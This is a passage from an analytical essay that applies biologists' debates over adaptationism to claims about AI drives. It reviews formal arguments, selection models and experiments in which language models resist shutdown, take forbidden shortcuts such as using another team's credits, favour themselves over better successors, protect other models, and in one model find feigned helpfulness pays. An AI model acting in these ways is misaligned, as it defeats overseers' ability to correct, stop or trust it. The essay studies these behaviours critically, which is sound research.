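Some adaptationists might prefer the more modest claim that selection is usually the *most* important cause of a trait. Zhang argues that causes often can't be compared this way. In Williams's example of the gene that hardens both bones and arteries, selection spread the gene, and the gene's double effect meant that hard arteries came with strong bones. The hard arteries depend on both causes together, so we can't say which contributed more, just as we can't say whether a field's area is due more to its length or its width.

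Zhang also doubts that the general test is worth doing. He compares its result to the center of gravity of all the socks on Earth, which someone might be curious about but which has no scientific value. This seems too dismissive. With a reliable figure for how often traits are optimal, biologists would know how much confidence to place in an adaptive explanation before testing it. His doubt that anyone could get a figure covering all traits is more convincing.

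Most modelers are not trying to show what the test requires. Potochnik holds that success in the weak use of a model supports only U, however often it happens. Orzack and Sober go a little further and think a correct prediction of direction supports I. On either view, thousands of optimality models could succeed without showing that most traits are optimal.

### Why related species count for less

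Testing the same trait in many species may not produce many independent results. Suppose pale fur hides mice on sand, and a biologist finds ten species of desert mice that are all pale. If each species evolved its color separately, and pale and dark fur were equally likely without selection for camouflage, the chance that all ten would be pale by luck is 1 in 1,024. If all ten inherited pale fur from one ancestor, the color evolved only once, and the chance is 1 in 2.

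In 1985 the American biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a method that deals with this by comparing differences between close relatives. Suppose a biologist finds ten pairs of sister species, each with one species on sand and one on dark soil. Any difference in color within a pair must have arisen after those two species split, so the ten pairs are ten separate tests.

The octopuses, squid and cuttlefish that breed once and die may not be independent evidence, since they may have inherited the habit from a few ancestors or even one. The fig wasps are also related to each other and live in similar ways. Orzack and Sober note that a trait in a fruit fly and a trait in a vertebrate can count as separate cases, but that two populations of one species may not. Traits within a population can also overlap, so Orzack and Sober counted three related sex ratio behaviors in *Nasonia* as one.

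Inherited traits can still be evidence of selection. If mutations keep producing dark mice and predators keep removing them, selection is maintaining pale fur in every species. But to show this, a biologist has to observe predators removing the dark mice, because the pale fur alone could be left over from the ancestor.

Godfrey-Smith also suggests testing whether a species looks more like its close relatives or like distant relatives that live in the same way. A dolphin is much more closely related to a cow than to a shark, but its outline is more like the shark's. When distantly related animals repeatedly evolve the same form in the same surroundings, that is good evidence that selection can overcome much of the influence of ancestry, though the shared form need not be the best one available.

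### Selection measured in the wild

Biologists can also look for selection directly, by measuring animals or plants in the wild and recording which of them survive and breed. They often summarize the results with the formula

w = 1 + βz + ½γz²

where w is fitness relative to the average and z is how far an individual's trait is from the average, in standard deviations. β measures whether selection favors more or less of the trait. γ measures whether it favors average individuals (if γ is negative) or extreme ones (if γ is positive). In a population centered on an optimum, β should be close to zero and γ should be negative.

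In 2001 Joel Kingsolver and colleagues collected more than 2,500 such estimates from 63 studies of 62 species. The median absolute value of β was 0.16, so an individual one standard deviation from the average for a trait typically had about 16% higher or lower fitness. Negative values of γ were no more common than positive ones. These results seem to suggest that selection is widespread and that few populations are at an optimum.

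The second conclusion doesn't follow. Most of the studies had fewer than 135 individuals. If half of 134 animals survive, sampling error alone will typically produce an apparent β of about 0.06, even without selection. Most studies also measured only part of fitness. Even if the average litter size was the best compromise between survival and number of births, a study that recorded only survival might find selection for small litters, while one that counted only births might find selection for large ones.

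In 2008, John Stinchcombe and colleagues pointed out that many researchers had forgotten to double a regression coefficient when calculating γ, so the published values were often half what they should have been. Adam Siepielski and colleagues reported in 2009 that selection often changed strength and direction from year to year. If so, an optimum might move before a population could reach it. In 2012, however, Michael Morrissey and Jarrod Hadfield reanalyzed repeated measurements and found that much of this variation was sampling error, and that selection was fairly consistent over time.

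These studies are good evidence that selection acts on many traits in living populations, but they can't show how many traits are optimal. More than 80% of Kingsolver's estimates were for body measurements, and very few were for behavior, which optimality modelers study most.

### Where the general claim stands

Biologists have confirmed that selection is an important cause of many traits. The late-breeding flies, the dung flies and the measurements in the wild support this, and few pluralists denied it. They have also confirmed many conditional predictions about which way a trait will change when its advantages and disadvantages change, but fewer exact ones.

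The claim that most traits are locally optimal remains untested, and it may not be testable until someone specifies which traits to sample. Whether adaptationism is right may also depend on the range of forms one considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith that adaptationism can be right about small differences, where populations are often near the best of the nearby forms, and wrong about large ones, where constraints explain why whole regions of possible forms are empty. For example, a dung fly may mate for nearly the best length of time even though its overall form is far from the best possible for an insect.

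Many biologists have settled for the methodological claim. Brandon and Rausher wrote that looking for adaptation could remain valuable even if empirical adaptationism were false or untestable. But John Maynard Smith conceded that optimality models would be useless if organisms were not well adapted at all. So the method still depends on a weak version of the empirical claim, which the evidence supports.

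Narrower generalizations are easier to test. Under Allen's rule, for example, warm-blooded animals tend to have shorter ears, tails and bills in colder climates, which reduces heat loss. Biologists know which traits to measure and why the pattern should exist. The rule has many exceptions, and most researchers who study it try to find out when it holds rather than whether it holds in more than half of all cases.

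## Whether the biological precedent applies to AI systems

Researchers could study the drive claim as they study Allen's rule, by asking under which conditions an AI agent will try to stay in operation or acquire resources. An argument from the biological precedent recommends this:

1. Natural selection is a powerful optimizing process, and it produced survival and resource-seeking only where they generally helped organisms reproduce.
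2. AI systems resemble the products of selection in the respects that matter.
3. Claims about AI drives should therefore state their conditions, and researchers should test them case by case.

The great tits, the lobelias and the redback spiders support the first premise, but "only where they helped" can still mean nearly everywhere if the conditions in which they help are common. Semelparity is rare, and most animals spend much of their lives finding food and avoiding death.

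The second premise is harder to judge because three different processes could take the place of natural selection for AI systems. The agent may reason about which means serve its goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect. Training may shape its behavior directly. Or systems may compete, so that some kinds spread and others disappear.

| In place of selection | What it favors | Biological findings that bear on it |
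|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reasoning | Actions that serve the agent's goal | Foraging models, suicidal reproduction |
| Training | Behavior that earned reward in training | The phenotypic gambit, the fig wasps' sons-first habit |
| Competition among systems | Systems that leave the most copies | Fitness versus survival, the aging dispute |

### An agent that reasons about means

An agent that works out the best means to its goal is more like the imaginary animal in an optimality model than like any real animal. If we knew the agent's goal, we could calculate its best behavior the way foraging theorists calculate a bee's. But the claim about AI drives is supposed to hold even when nobody knows the goal, so philosophers have asked what an agent with random goals would do.

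In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with a random score for how much it wants each possible outcome. Each score is independent of the others, has the same average, and is equally likely to be high or low. The agent takes the action with the highest expected score.

Given only two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them destroys it. With more actions, or with one choice leading to another, Gallow finds three biases:

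- **Leaving less to chance.** An action with one certain result gets that result's score, which may be very high or very low. An action with many possible results gets an average of their scores, which is usually middling and so is less often the best.
- **Keeping its present desires.** Suppose the agent can choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or first adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it whichever of two outcomes it now prefers, and changing them gives it only one. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be its favorite, it keeps its desires two times out of three.
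- **Having more choices later.** Suppose the agent sees a new prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and any of them is equally likely to be its favorite, it turns down the first prize nine times out of ten.

These biases can be slight. In one of Gallow's examples, three actions have 38%, 33% and 29% chances of being the best. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

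Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. Becoming more intelligent may even leave more to chance, since the agent can't foresee what it would then choose. Wanting more choices is also not the same as wanting to survive. In his version of Russian roulette, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger. Pulling the trigger kills it one time in six and otherwise gives it the same choice again. An agent that settles on a plan at the start will probably begin by pulling the trigger, because only one of its many possible plans begins with the safe option.

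Tarsney reaches a conclusion more favorable to the drive claim. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent that survives can usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed, by doing nothing, and it has other options too. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely than not to choose survival, and may accept some risk to secure it. Tarsney applies similar reasoning to free information and, more tentatively, to all-purpose resources such as money and computing power.

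The philosophers Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than they seem to. Tarsney treats being destroyed and being alive but idle as the same outcome. Gallow allows the agent to care about the difference, so an agent choosing between only those two is equally likely to pick either. But if shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets the agent choose among nine, then on Gallow's reasoning too the agent stays on nine times out of ten, other things being equal.

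Most choices open some possibilities and close others, which is why Tarsney thinks that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give it. An agent that buys a faster computer gains some abilities, but it can no longer spend that money on anything else. Foraging theorists dealt with such tradeoffs by measuring what the animal gives up. They couldn't predict how long a bee would stay on a flower just from knowing that food is useful, and the usefulness of power is an equally poor basis for predicting how much of it an agent will seek.

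Neither philosopher claims that developers will build agents with random goals. Gallow thinks it is fair to object that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

### Giving up survival for the goal

Gallow mentions an agent whose only goal is to die, which has no reason to preserve itself. A defender of the drive claim can dismiss that goal as freakish. Suicidal reproduction is a better counterexample because selection favors reproduction in every species, and it still favors breeding over survival when the two conflict.

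The same can happen to a reasoning agent with an ordinary task. Suppose one plan has a 95% chance of success but ends with the agent's shutdown, and another has a 90% chance and leaves it running. An agent that cares only about this task should choose the first plan, but an agent that also cares about what it could do afterwards should choose the second if that is worth more to it than 5% of the value of completing the task.

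This calculation can also favor survival very strongly. Like the long-lived ocean quahog, an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible has much to gain by surviving. It never finishes, so shutdown would always prevent nearly all the progress it could make. An agent whose task ends has less reason to resist shutdown afterwards, unless it keeps checking its work, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips.

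Suicidal reproduction is evidence against a universal drive to survive, but it doesn't give us reason to expect agents with open-ended goals to accept being switched off. An agent's willingness to be switched off doesn't show that it is harmless, either. A honeybee worker dies defending a colony that goes on without her. If many copies of an AI agent share one goal, Hamilton's rule applies with a relatedness of 1, and each copy should sacrifice itself whenever this helps the others achieve more than it could have achieved itself.

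### What training produces

In reinforcement learning, a system receives numerical rewards for its actions, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about the best possible policies in this setting, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Thorstad describes their aim as showing that, in some sense, "most" reward functions favor keeping options open.

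Suppose an agent's reward depends only on the state it ends in. Shutdown leads to one end state, and staying on lets the agent choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. In 18 of them, the highest reward is on one of the three states the agent can reach only by staying on, so the best policy avoids shutdown.

Predicting what a trained system will do from what an optimal policy would do requires assuming that training finds the best policy. This means assuming that the system tries every option often enough for reward to strengthen it. The phenotypic gambit rests on a similar assumption about mutation. A system that never has a chance to disable its off switch during training can't earn a reward for doing so, however useful that would be.

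Biologists who assume optimality also have two advantages. They choose a definite currency, such as eggs fertilized per minute, while the theorem's count of reward functions includes ones no developer would use. They can also check their predictions, as the dung fly researchers did by timing real matings. Developers know what reward they used, so they could work more like biologists by asking what that reward favors.

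Even a system that earns as much reward as possible may not be trying to earn reward. Around 1990 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued that organisms carry out their adaptations and do not pursue fitness as such. For example, the fig wasp *C. arabicus* lays her sons first even when this leaves her with fewer daughters. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued similarly that reward strengthens whatever processes in an AI system led to it, and that the resulting agent may want something other than reward, if it wants anything. This also limits the use of his own theorem as a forecast, because an agent that isn't maximizing a reward function need not behave like the best policy for one.

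If trained agents resemble the wasp, they may lack a drive that would be useful to them because nothing in training depended on it, or they may have a drive that is no longer useful. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another system learned to harvest trees where there were many, and in new surroundings it chopped so fast that it destroyed the forest. Both kept gathering resources that their tasks did not require, when a forager in a good optimality model would have stopped.

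These examples complicate the argument from precedent. The agents' acquisitiveness depended on what had earned reward in the past rather than on what was useful now. Someone who knew only the task would therefore have predicted less acquisitiveness than the agents showed.

Thorstad doubts that such errors will become catastrophic. The examples come from very simple systems, and he thinks that training on a wide range of material makes mistakes less likely. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for the right reasons. Its answer shows that it could recognize a bad plan when someone described it, but is weaker evidence about what an agent would do while pursuing a long task with the means to act.

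### Competition and domestication

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems directly. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, his argument starts from Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet these conditions in a competitive economy. Since selection usually produces selfish creatures and favors altruism only in special circumstances, he expects advanced AI systems to become selfish and seek dominance.

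Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they call these a bare minimum. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they think AI development is much less so than the evolution of wild animals. Companies copy one another's innovations, so lineages mix. New systems may depart sharply from old ones. Above all, engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, and people decide which systems to keep.

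They compare this to domestication. Breeders can select for docility and obedience, and an animal that doesn't please them leaves no young, however fiercely it competes. The domestic silk moth can barely fly and depends on people to breed, yet it has left a great many descendants.

The fitness claim also exposes a weakness in Hendrycks's inference. Selection favors the traits that leave the most copies, and self-preservation may not be one of them. If developers delete systems that resist shutdown and copy those that allow it, competition will favor systems that allow shutdown. But breeders get the traits that actually affect which parents they choose, and other traits may come with them. Similarly, customers who prefer agents that persist with difficult tasks might also get agents that are harder to interrupt.

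Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems would gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how long people will control which systems multiply, and how well people will choose.

### When selection would favor helping people

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) address this question in *Alignment by Socialization* with a mathematical model of a lineage of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy either completes its task or follows a rule of conduct, and only copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce. Suppose the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in 20%. A lineage that always chooses the task dies out the first time following the rule is rewarded. The lineage that grows fastest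 in the long run has 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always chose the task.

If the environment rewards only the task, selection favors agents that care only about the task. An agent that has learned good conduct from human rewards can also lose it if later training rewards only the task, though in one version of the model, agents with more human experience take longer to lose it.

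Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favor AI systems that help people at some cost to themselves. An "aligned" copy in their model spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to humans, while a "self-directed" copy spends everything on its own replication. In each generation there is a probability p of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once, after which humans restore some of the copies. They restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what human help provides, the share of aligned behavior that selection favors is

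p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 100% if it is more than 1. (The formula requires s to be above one half.)

Suppose failures strike in 2% of generations and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources. If humans never restore the wrong copies and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favors 20% aligned behavior. If humans are right 95% of the time, the share falls to about 15%. The share reaches zero if human accuracy drops below about 86%. It also reaches zero, however accurate humans are, if the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as they can.

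Benefits that all lineages share don't make selection favor alignment. If an aligned lineage makes people richer and those people then support every AI system equally, its competitors gain as much as it does without giving anything up. Rewards aimed at aligned copies in ordinary times are much more effective. If those rewards are targeted with 95% accuracy, a reward worth about 11% of what a copy normally earns would make selection favor fully aligned behavior.

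Lo and Zhao also show how these conditions could disappear. AI lineages may put resources into restoring themselves, or become so numerous that each gets too little human help. People may stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. And selection may favor too small a share of aligned behavior for humans to survive alongside a growing AI population.

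Like the models of aging and outside danger, this one can lead to opposite conclusions depending on conditions that nobody has measured. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their main formula assumes that copies choose independently. If all the copies in a lineage always act alike, a mixture of behaviors no longer protects the lineage, and selection favors whichever single behavior does better.

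### Where organisms and AI agents differ

Selection favors organisms by a single measure, the number of descendants they leave, so the fact that clams and wasps both seek food is poor evidence that agents with *different* goals will converge on the same means. This is a serious problem for anyone who cites animals in support of the drive claim, but less of a problem for the argument from precedent. If how much an animal acquires depends on its circumstances even when every animal serves the same end, then how much an AI agent acquires should depend on both its circumstances and its goal. Competition could also subject AI systems to a shared measure, the number of copies they leave, whatever their individual goals.

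A second difference is that a reasoning agent can plan past a local optimum. Selection can't turn a leaping kangaroo into a running one if the stage in between is clumsy, but an agent can accept a temporary loss for a later gain it foresees. Fewer of the biologists' constraints therefore apply to the agent, so it should come closer to doing what its goal requires, whether that means seizing resources or ignoring them.

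Stating conditions and then testing case by case also works less well for agents that plan. A wasp that has laid her sons first in ten figs will probably do the same in the eleventh. But an agent that has let people switch it off ten times may have done so because it had no way to prevent it. Its behavior could change the first time it finds a way, without any new training or selection. Tests of such an agent are informative only if they include the conditions that would change its calculation.

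An agent that directs its own improvement may also change much faster than a species. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population whose environment suddenly changes. In its example, only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for the new conditions. Removing 99% of the resulting loss in growth takes about 145 generations through selection alone, about 22 if individuals pass on what they learn, and about six if they also create and test a variant of themselves in each generation.

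The third difference, that developers choose what to keep, is the strongest reason to expect AI systems to lack the drives of wild animals. But it depends on whether developers can judge what they are choosing. In the model of human and AI coevolution, people can penalize systems that seem self-directed by limiting how much they replicate. Suppose helping humans reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and people misjudge one system in ten. If the penalty is below about 12%, being openly self-directed is the best strategy. If it is above about 56%, pretending to help is better than helping, because systems that really help are sometimes penalized by mistake.

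In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, if developers aim at the wrong target, agents that search harder reach the wrong behavior sooner and stay there, while their measured performance keeps improving. Suppose the best behavior is to choose one action 60% of the time, but the developers' test rewards choosing it 55% of the time. Selection in the real environment still favors individuals that choose it 60% of the time, but so weakly that they would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

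## Experiments on AI drives judged by the biologists' standards

Most of the agents that researchers have tested for drives are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can work on a computer if given the tools. In these tests, the models sometimes carry on after an order to stop, or use resources that the rules reserve for others. Omohundro's reasoning explains both behaviors, but so do other accounts. A behavior's plausible usefulness is as weak as evidence of a drive as a trait's was as evidence of an adaptation in the dispute over spandrels.

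### Five questions for an experiment

The biologists' experience suggests five questions to ask about any experiment on AI drives:

1. Did the researchers test rival explanations? Barash left out the control that would have shown whether his bluebirds had simply got used to the dummy.
2. Did they change how useful the behavior was while keeping everything else the same?
3. Did they predict how much of the behavior they would see, or only that they would see some?
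4. Do different models behave alike, or does the average describe none of them?
5. Did they choose models and situations fairly, and allow for the fact that related models are not independent evidence?

Several explanations other than a drive are worth testing. The model may just be following its instruction to finish the task. It may be playing a role the scenario suggests, such as the threatened computer in science fiction. It may be imitating arguments for survival in its training text. Or it may have received two conflicting instructions and misjudged which one took priority.

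*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes two tests that would separate some of these. One uses multiple-choice questions about situations in which the model has no task, to see whether it prefers power as an end in itself. The other gives it a task that power would help it complete. The drive claim concerns only power as a means, so a model that chose power equally often in both tests would not support it.

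### Removing the usefulness of a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to the biologists' standards, because it changed one circumstance at a time. It gave ten models seven tasks of the kind a company might give a remote assistant, such as dealing with a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions broke a rule. Some shortcuts were standard examples of AI drives, such as taking another team's credits or keeping a machine running past its scheduled shutdown, while others were merely convenient. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards, so the results did not depend on what the models said about themselves.

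Each model did each task three times in each of eight versions, for 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

| Version of the task | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut useful but forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, with the model under observation | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague rule | 14 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Baseline, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
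| Shortcut useful and permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut useful but forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

(The paper prints the first and last counts. The others follow from its percentage-point differences and its total.)

The two versions that permitted the shortcut differed only in whether it helped. Its use fell from 17 runs in the version where it helped to one in the version where it didn't, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. Neither permission nor a habit of trying every available tool would explain that drop.

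The comparison does not show that usefulness leads models to break rules, because the rules allowed the shortcut in both versions. The evidence for that is the increase in rule-breaking runs from 4 to 37, or 15.7 percentage points, when the researchers blocked the official route. But they changed the official route, not the shortcut, and a model that has just failed with the approved tools may be more willing to try anything. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore limit the result to the way these particular tasks work.

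The researchers also audited the 86 cases with help from other AI models, and confirmed that in 83 of them the model took the shortcut in order to do the task. Two of the three doubtful cases came from the blocked version, so the correct count for that version may be closer to 35 than 37. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, the model had tried the official route first. Role-play probably does not explain most of these cases. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts showed clear signs that the model suspected a test, and in ten of those it did not take the shortcut, although a model can suspect a test without writing so.

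Raising the stakes made no difference, but this is at most weak evidence against usefulness. As long as the official route was open, the models completed 98.9% of the tasks, nearly always by that route. The shortcut could add very little to the chance of success, so it was worth little however much success mattered. A better test would raise the stakes with the official route blocked, and none of the eight versions does this.

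The researchers did not predict how often the models would take the shortcut, but an agent that cared only about finishing its task should take it in every blocked run where it would work. The models took it in 18% of blocked runs. In one blocked run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and left the task unfinished. In the same situation, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, used another team's credits and wrote that the finance department would reconcile them later.

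A defender of the drive claim could say that training had counteracted the drive in the other 82%. That claim needs evidence other than the shortfall itself, and the experiments provide some. Permission alone raised use of the shortcut from 4 runs to 17. The researchers also repeated the blocked version with the two models and three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, and the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles, a clear statement of the rule, and an approved way to record the obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but they support the view that rules restrained the models.

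### Ten models are not ten independent tests

Few of the models had rates close to the 5.1% average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, or 66.3%. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, although no cases in 168 runs is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. The cases were just as unevenly spread across tasks, with three of the seven tasks producing 73 cases, or 84.9%.

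The two Gemini models come from the same developer and are probably no more independent than two closely related species. Runs of the same task also resemble each other. The Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the other eight models. If all 1,680 runs were independent, the 95% range for that difference would be about 10.7 to 18.9 points. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recalculated the range by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random and got 5.2 to 26.6 points. Drawing models at random as well widened it to 3.4 to 28.4 points. Gemini models probably did behave differently on tasks like these, but the 1,680 runs are much weaker evidence than 1,680 independent runs would be.

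### Models that carried on after a shutdown warning

The best-known experiments on self-preservation come from Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior. They first published the experiments in 2025, and *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* extends them to more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models worked through simple math problems until a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer more problems. In some conditions, the resistance rate reached 97%.

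Thorstad examines these results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction about it. He finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. When a user asked them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction to prioritize shutdown over everything else lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

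*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's first report, also found that clearer instructions reduced resistance, although OpenAI's models often still resisted in those tests. The later paper found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Moving the instruction does not change how useful survival is, so usefulness alone cannot explain the difference.

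Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's experiment and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When they made clear that allowing shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting shutdown.

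According to Thorstad, the models also stopped resisting when the experimenters told them they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. This is the most informative result in the exchange, because an agent with a strong drive to survive should resist more when it learns that it faces permanent deletion.

The Palisade researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive, and agreed that the models were mostly trying to complete the task. They disputed only the claim that giving shutdown top priority always eliminated resistance, because it had not done so in their own tests. Palisade has since written that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore harder to interrupt.

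So the two groups largely agree about the cause, but it is still unclear how far the result generalizes. In these experiments, an instruction gave the model a goal that shutdown would have stopped it from reaching. The drive claim requires a broader tendency to stay in operation for the sake of many different goals. One reader of *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suspected that there is no sharp line between the narrow behavior and the broader tendency, and expected a gradual change from one to the other. If so, models should begin to resist shutdown for the sake of later tasks as well as the current one. Researchers could test this by interrupting models just after they finish a task.

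Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from the Palisade results that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe:

- The task involved no serious harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The resistance that persisted was mostly in Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions and explanations can remove it.

All four are fair, but the last helps only when the person giving the order knows in advance which instructions will be unclear to the model.

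The reanalysis is also consistent with two explanations. The model may misinterpret which instruction takes priority, or it may interpret this correctly but give more weight to its task. In either case, it will resist less when the instruction is clearer. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to keep the instruction the same and change only whether continuing is useful.

### Stopping when the work no longer matters

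An experiment from the autumn of 2026 comes close to doing this. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop request at one of ten points in recordings of agents at work and observed what a model did next. They ran 63,000 tests in all, with seven models and six kinds of request. The models could check whether a request came from the authorized operator.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on programming problems, 3.6% of those on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those in sessions recorded with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model in any setting, at 11.7% on the command-line tasks.

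In all three settings, models complied most often with a message saying that the task had been cancelled and that nobody would use their changes. In the developers' sessions, they failed to comply with this message 0.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop. The cancellation message contained no order to stop, but it made finishing the work pointless, so the result fits the usefulness explanation well. However, the wordings also differed in other ways. In a smaller set of tests without the check on the operator, models complied most often when the request came from a human overseer.

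The effect of the request's timing differed by type of task. On programming problems, models carried on more often when the request came late in the work (1.2%) than early (0.3%), and more of them said they had nearly finished. On command-line tasks, the rate was highest around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

Palisade's experiment did not rule out doubt about who was giving the order as a rival explanation. Without a check that the request was genuine, Qwen's failure rate on command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. The check came with a reminder that could have drawn attention to the request, so the loss of the reminder may explain some of the increase. Doubt does not explain every failure, because 60.8% of those in the developers' sessions came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter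 of the failures in those sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first, though a stated reason may not be the real cause.

### Choosing between oneself and a better successor

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with written questions rather than tasks on a computer. Each model read the test scores of two AI systems, one in use and one that might replace it, and recommended which to use. The possible replacement always had the better average score. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as the replacement. The researchers counted a case of self-preservation bias when a model recommended keeping the old system while answering as that system, but recommended the new one while answering as the replacement.

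The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. To check that the models were not just being cautious about upgrades, the researchers also had them judge the same scores from an outsider's position. In the most biased models, the outsider's answers agreed fairly well with those given as the replacement, but not with those given as the system in use.

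The drive claim does not predict these results, though they are often taken to bear on instrumental convergence. An agent that wants to survive in order to get a job done should welcome a successor that does the job better. A model that rejects such a successor is either favoring itself for some other reason or playing the part of a threatened employee.

Role-play is a serious alternative explanation here, because the prompt assigns the model a role. Telling one version of Qwen to accept replacement reduced its rate from 76.6% to 32.1%. The rate for the version that reasons before answering fell from 33.2% to 19.7% when it was told it was taking part in an evaluation. Calling the successor a "competitor" raised the rate in both versions, and calling it an updated form of the same model lowered it.

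The bias also shrank as the successor's advantage grew, so the models responded to what would be lost by keeping the old system, but nobody had predicted how fast the bias should shrink.

Several comparisons in this study are between closely related models, so shared ancestry is less of a problem. Two models built on Qwen3-30B differed mainly in whether they reasoned before answering, and their rates were 76.6% without reasoning and 33.2% with it. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 85.6% and 41.6%. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. Reasoning seems to reduce the bias, although Migliarini and colleagues warn that it may also help a model recognize a test.

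A low rate does not always reflect good judgment. When the researchers used real models' names and scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any other model, including some with lower scores.

Fortune (2026) reported a result that is even harder to derive from the usefulness of one's own survival. Researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, and all seven acted to protect the other model. If the drive claim is confirmed both when a model protects itself and when it protects another, it has the same problem as the explanation of aggression in bluebirds.

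### Drives that come from training

Imitation alone can produce talk of self-preservation, whether or not that talk is useful. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model on short answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. They then tested it in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and another model scored how strongly it argued for itself. The effect was strongest when the training answers gave the fullest first-person reasons. In one conversation, the model acted as a university help desk and continued to recommend that the university keep it available after the user had repeatedly asked only for a short note.

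Training rewarded this model only for imitating the examples, not for staying in operation. The experiment shows that imitation is enough to produce such talk, but not that ordinary models learned it this way. The researchers also measured only arguments in conversation, not attempts to prevent a shutdown.

Self-preserving preferences can also arise as by-products. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes work in which researchers trained models to claim to be conscious and found that the models also acquired preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring.

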